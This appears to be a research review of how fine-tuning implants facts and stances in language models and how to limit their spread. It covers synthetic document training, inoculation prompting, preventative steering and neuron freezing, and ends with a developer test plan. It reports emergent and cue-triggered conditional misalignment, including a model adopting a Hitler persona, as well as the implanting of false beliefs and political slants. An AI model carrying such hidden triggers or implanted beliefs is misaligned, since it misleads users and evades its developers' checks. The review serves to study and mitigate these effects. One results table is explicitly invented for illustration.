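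Several experiments varied the training documents. Stating the fact directly and keeping the documents consistent with one another strengthened the belief, while realistic formatting mattered much less. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none at all made no clear difference. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more distinct prompts to generate them hardly affected answers to direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the fact in loosely related reasoning. The belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. For plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well. For one obvious falsehood, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief from 80% to 50%, even with the same number of training updates.

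Generated chats implanted the facts as strongly as documents did when the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's words, but less strongly with the standard loss, which covers only the assistant's. Much of the difference between the two formats may therefore come from how much of the text the model learns to predict.

The study covers isolated facts, and its authors caution that values and connected systems of belief may behave differently. One implanted claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F. A debate can show a model that this is false, but no fact of that kind settles whether an assistant should favour markets or speak warmly. The results support using documents to make the factual basis of a stance durable, but they do not show that the stance itself would survive the same debate.

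### Which features of the data help

Variety in the wording of the pressure is the best-supported feature. Chua and colleagues changed this variety while keeping the method the same, and the benefit extended to cues absent from the training data. Direct evidence also supports using the current model's own answers as targets to reduce sycophancy. The evidence is weaker for harmful requests, where training on answers from the previous generation of models sometimes worked as well as training on the current model's answers. Removing claims that the model cannot judge helped Wei and colleagues' larger models, and it matters mainly when the targets are correct answers from outside the model.

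Varied documents have been shown to improve indirect reasoning, which is different from resistance to challenge. Self-written transcripts improved persistence in a second turn, but some or all of that gain could have come from the extra training.

Other features might help but have not been tested in a comparable way. Adding paraphrases of the questions, all with the same answer, might reduce the failure on reworded questions. Adding conversations in which the user gives reasons over several turns, and the assistant responds to them without giving way, might reduce the failure on arguments. Explanations of the policy might also help, since they improved behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but those tests did not involve a user arguing against the policy.

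Any such dataset also needs cases where the assistant should yield, such as a valid correction or a reasonable request for a different tone. A developer can test whether the model distinguishes these cases by pairing each test of unjustified pressure with a similar conversation in which the user is right. If the model holds firm equally often in both, it has learned to resist users in general, and a developer who looked only at the unjustified-pressure score would miss this.

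## Ways to limit unwanted spread

A developer may want a model to favour markets in answers about tax without changing its other answers. Training less would reduce the spread but also weaken the intended stance, since Mukherjee and colleagues found that a trained behaviour and its spread increase together. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which a learning rate of zero prevents all emergent misalignment but teaches the model nothing. A useful method has to reduce the spread more than it weakens the intended stance.

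### Mixing in ordinary data

Graham and colleagues retrained their economics models with 200 generic examples added to the 200 economics ones. The generic examples covered programming, productivity and practical tasks, with no obvious political content. The researchers again made four passes through the data, so they used each economics answer as often as before.

| | Market-friendly | Left-leaning |
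|---|---|---|
| Average shift on ten political topics, economics data only | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| Average shift with generic data mixed in | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| Topics still measurably shifted after mixing | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The left-leaning model kept half its shift, while the market-friendly one kept a measurable shift only on the environment and on science. Graham and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's original leftward lean, which works with the left-leaning dataset and against the market-friendly one. These figures cover only untrained topics, so they don't measure how much of the economics stance remained after the mixing.

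Mixing also weakens the traces that narrow training leaves inside a model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{n,j}\right)$$

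Here *j* is the position of the token and *N* is the number of texts. The average difference was related to the training topic even though the web texts were not. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the researchers could translate the difference into words such as "stocks" and "investments". A language model given these clues identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the fine-tuned models. Without the clues, it identified the subject for 39%, even with ten times as many chances to question the models.

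The researchers suggest that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example shares the same subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. Adding web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact weakened the traces, even at one web text for every ten documents. With equal amounts, the traces no longer revealed the subject on average. Llama 3.2 1B lost its traces with the smallest amount of web text but also learned the false fact less well. The web text impaired this learning less in two other small models. The experiment did not measure stance, so weaker traces are only indirect evidence of less spread.

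The choice of ordinary examples matters too. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that randomly chosen examples reduced misalignment only moderately and made answers less coherent. They got better results by choosing examples that a misaligned model finds much less probable than an aligned one does. Each example *d* received the score

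$$s_d = \frac{L_{\text{mis}}(d) - L_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{L_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

where *L* is the average loss per token of the answer and ε is a small number that stops very low losses from dominating the ranking. Ignoring ε, an answer with losses of 2.4 and 1.2 scores 1, and one with losses of 1.3 and 1.2 scores about 0.08. The first gives training more to correct. Many of the top-scoring answers were refusals, which made the model less coherent, so the researchers removed them. The resulting mixture gave the best overall balance of the methods they compared.

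A developer could adapt this to politics by choosing ordinary answers to which a market-friendly model assigns low probability and the original model assigns high probability. The developer would have to train the market-friendly model first, and nobody has reported testing this approach.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes the instruction when using the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this with mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, GPT-4.1 learned both habits. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was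 to capitalise instead, the model answered in Spanish without the capitals.

This is probably because the loss function makes training change the model most on words to which it assigns low probability. The instruction makes Spanish words probable before training starts, so training has much less to change. It does not make capitals more probable, so the model still has to learn them.

An experiment with invented associations supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues taught a Qwen model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training.

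The method, here telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant, also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating on tasks or unpopular tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A similarly worded instruction that did not mention flawed code had no such effect, so the instruction has to describe the trait.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Wichers and colleagues, describes a way to choose the instruction without training a model on each candidate. Developers can compare candidates on the original model, because instructions that bring out the unwanted trait more strongly before training tend to suppress it better afterwards.

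Inoculation is therefore also unreliable for traits a prompt cannot bring out. In Riché and colleagues' experiments, it failed to suppress hate speech in a model that refused to produce it when prompted. Inoculation can also suppress wanted behaviour. The Spanish instruction made GPT-4.1 learn capitals less well, and Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation against evil behaviour interfered with the narrow task. For a market-friendly fine-tune, an instruction to hold conservative views on crime might weaken the economics stance, because the model associates the two.

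*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this drawback by leaving some examples without the instruction. The researchers use a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, and pair them with varied prompts that don't request the unwanted trait. The clean examples make up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeat them until they fill 25% of the training positions. All other examples carry the inoculation instruction.

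Across six combinations of model and traits, including one with sycophancy as the unwanted trait, this version kept more of the wanted trait than ordinary inoculation on average, and left less of the unwanted trait in every combination. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts helped less. Treating a mixed example as clean increased the unwanted trait, while treating a clean example as mixed made little difference, so inoculating is the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

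### Behaviour that returns in the training context

Dubiński and colleagues tested mixing, later corrective training and inoculation, and found that all three could leave misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. They call this conditional misalignment. A low misalignment score on standard questions therefore does not show that any of these methods has removed the unwanted behaviour.

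The table gives rates on the eight standard questions. The cue for mixing and corrective training was the system prompt that requests a Python string. The cue for the control dataset, in which users request insecure code for teaching, presented the questions as class material.

| Training | Model | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
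| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | at most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

Later corrective training left far less misalignment than mixing did, but what remained was still about ten times as frequent with the cue as without it. The share of code in the mixtures made surprisingly little difference. With the cue, GPT-4o was nearly as misaligned when code made up 20% of the data as when it made up 90%. The teaching result also depends on the model, since GPT-4o reached only 0.3% with the class framing.

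Mixing probably has this effect because, unlike a purely harmful dataset, it trains the model to tell the two kinds of data apart. The model fits the mixture best by behaving well on chat and badly on code. It may use formatting to distinguish them, and a formatting cue can then bring back harmful answers on any subject.

A developer who wants market-friendly answers only on economics wants the slant to depend on the topic, but the model may learn to make it depend on something else. If all the economics examples are in academic prose and the other examples are casual, an academically worded question about prisons could also get a market-friendly answer. Adding neutral academic answers on other subjects should make prose style a less useful cue, although Graham and colleagues did not try this.

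Inoculation can create new cues that trigger the unwanted behaviour. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction also gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, such as one telling it to be truth-seeking. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Dubiński and colleagues found an even stronger effect when they trained a model on 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the format of those answers. Inoculating it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing usually brought this rate close to zero, but repeating the instruction at test time raised it to nearly 100%. Even a test-time instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes brought the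 persona back. Results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced fewer unexpected triggers.

Anthropic reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in its production reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it worked better there partly because the model trained on its own answers and reasoning. They tested both features with deliberately wrong trivia answers. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, the inoculation prompt produced misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite instructions no longer produced any misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on another model's answers and reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning. A change of format caused part of that drop, since training on answers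 with the reasoning removed gave 6.3%.

### Supplying the trait through activations or an adapter

Preventative steering follows the same logic as inoculation but uses a persona vector instead of an instruction. The developer adds the vector for the unwanted trait to the activations at one layer during training, then removes it afterwards. For example, if fitting the training answers requires a more sycophantic internal state, the vector supplies some of it, so the weights need to change less in that direction.

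Kaczér and colleagues found that steering with an evil vector prevented emergent misalignment very well in supervised fine-tuning and kept answers coherent. But it interfered with the narrow task, and in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning it at all.

The results for conversational traits are weaker. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models on data showing sycophancy or hallucination. Without steering, the trained traits scored between 89% and 100%. The table gives the scores at the strongest steering setting and the success rate of adversarial requests for harmful content after hallucination training.

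| Model | Sycophancy remaining | Hallucination remaining | Harmful requests that succeeded, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% / 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% / 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% / 6.3% |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than hallucination. This side effect was welcome here because the training had apparently weakened the models' refusals. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, and on the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe prompts in another test rose from 42% to 59%. Scores for general knowledge and coherence barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these effects. Each figure comes from a single run.

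Riché and colleagues supply the trait with a LoRA adapter instead of a vector. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and keep it attached while training a second adapter on the real data. Afterwards, they keep only the second adapter. This method works even for traits that a prompt cannot bring out, and it produced fewer and weaker unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting.

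The basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but also lost more of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Versions that learn when to apply the first adapter kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less and created more triggers. The adapters gave the best trade-offs on average over nine combinations of traits, but the uncertainty is too large to say by how much. They also need a separate dataset that shows the unwanted trait.

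### Restricting what training can change

Soligo, Turner and colleagues showed that penalising a model for departing from the original model's token probabilities can keep a harmful lesson narrow. But the penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training data and found that it hindered an artificial arithmetic task that required answers unlike the original model's. Riché and colleagues applied it to neutral data, and it performed worst of the methods they compared. But they were testing wanted traits that should also generalise, such as speaking French, so their result is less discouraging for a developer who wants a stance to stay on one topic.

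Zhang and colleagues restrict training more selectively. During fine-tuning, they freeze the general political neurons (the ones that changed most on all six of their topics) by setting their gradients to zero. On Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced their measure of spread to other topics from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, or by about a third. They call this a 20% reduction, which matches the absolute drop of 0.21. Freezing random neurons instead gave an average of 0.69.

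Freezing neurons reduced spread more for some training topics than for others. Spread from crime roughly halved, from 0.85 to 0.43, while spread from science fell only from 0.55 to 0.51. The models kept their stance on the trained topic, and the quality of their text hardly changed. Freezing more neurons did not always help, since spread rose again when the researchers selected from the top 25% instead of the top 5%.

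Most of the work comes before the final training. Finding the neurons required a left-leaning and a right-leaning model for each of the six topics. A developer training a different stance, such as warmth, would have to repeat the search with suitable opposing models. Removing a whole persona subspace is less selective, and in Nadaf's experiment it also removed what the fine-tune was meant to teach.

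It might seem safer just to keep every weight change small. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, show mathematically why that may not be enough. The researchers, from Google, New York University and Northwestern University, define spillover as the average squared change in a model's output on prompts outside the training set:

$$\text{Spill} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert f_{\text{after}}(x) - f_{\text{before}}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

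Suppose a toy model has two weights and multiplies them by the two numbers in its input. Fine-tuning must raise the output for the input (1, 0) by 1, and the smallest weight change that does this is (1, 0). The output for (0.6, 0.8) then rises by 0.6, so the spillover on that input is 0.18. The output for (0, 1) does not change. The accumulation account relies on the kind of overlap that (0.6, 0.8) has with (1, 0).

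For more general models, Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound of the form

$$\text{Spill} \ge c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\lVert r\rVert}{\sigma}\right)^2$$

where *r* is the gap between the original outputs and the training targets, σ is the greatest sensitivity of the training outputs to the weights, and *c* is a constant. The overlap γ is the smallest effect on the other prompts of a step of length one in any direction set by the training examples. In the toy case, with (0.6, 0.8) as the only other input, it is 0.6. If γ is above zero, the model cannot fit the examples without changing its other outputs.

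Their experiments on small artificial models are consistent with this. Penalising weight movement made the changes smaller, but spillover stayed large when the overlap was large. Outputs could also change more for inputs further from the training data. In the toy model, (6, 8) is much further from (1, 0) than (0.6, 0.8) is, yet its output rises by 6. The two inputs point in the same direction, so a distance based on angle would be the same for both.

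The proof assumes a squared-error loss, few examples and small weight changes, and the bound weakens as the number of examples grows. The proof offers a plausible explanation for spread in language models, but the researchers did not test any language models. They propose "tangent-aware" training, which would control the direction of weight changes as well as their size, but they do not supply a working method. A developer would also have to decide which other prompts to protect, and could easily leave out the ones that matter. Nadaf's attempt to remove persona directions from the weight updates barely reduced misalignment, so choosing the directions may be difficult.

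### A test plan

A developer can check for spread and compare these methods in five steps, shown here for the market-friendly economics stance.

1. **Preview the spread before training.** Ask the original model about many topics with five training examples in its prompt. Any shift marks a topic to watch, but the absence of one does not clear a topic.
2. **Train an opposite-stance twin.** Use the same questions and settings with left-leaning answers. Add a balanced version and a version with the chosen safeguard.
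3. **Vary tasks as well as topics.** Ask each model to answer questions, give advice, summarise articles and criticise arguments, both on economics and on subjects such as crime. Include requests from outside politics, and check accuracy, refusals and sycophancy separately.
4. **Reword every prompt.** Report the range across wordings as well as the average.
5. **Recreate the training context.** Repeat the prompts in academic prose, with economic vocabulary and with any system prompt used in training. After inoculation, include the exact instruction, similar ones and its opposite. Give the original model the same cues, in case they change its answers too.

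Ten topics and four tasks, with five prompts for each combination and three wordings of each prompt, make 600 prompts. Asking each with and without training cues makes 1,200, and collecting five answers to each gives 6,000 answers per model. A developer with less money could start with the topics that shifted in the preview and add a random sample of the others.

The invented results below show how to read the comparison. Negative numbers are shifts to the right.

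| | No safeguard | Less training | Ordinary data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| New economics questions | −0.24 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Criminal justice, plain wording | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Criminal justice, in the style of the training data | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.16 |

Less training halves every effect, including the intended stance. Mixing looks much better on the first two rows, because it keeps most of the economics stance and removes most of the spread. The last row shows that most of the slant on crime now depends on the style of the question. The developer could then add neutral answers about crime in the same academic style, retrain, and repeat the test with cues absent from the new examples.
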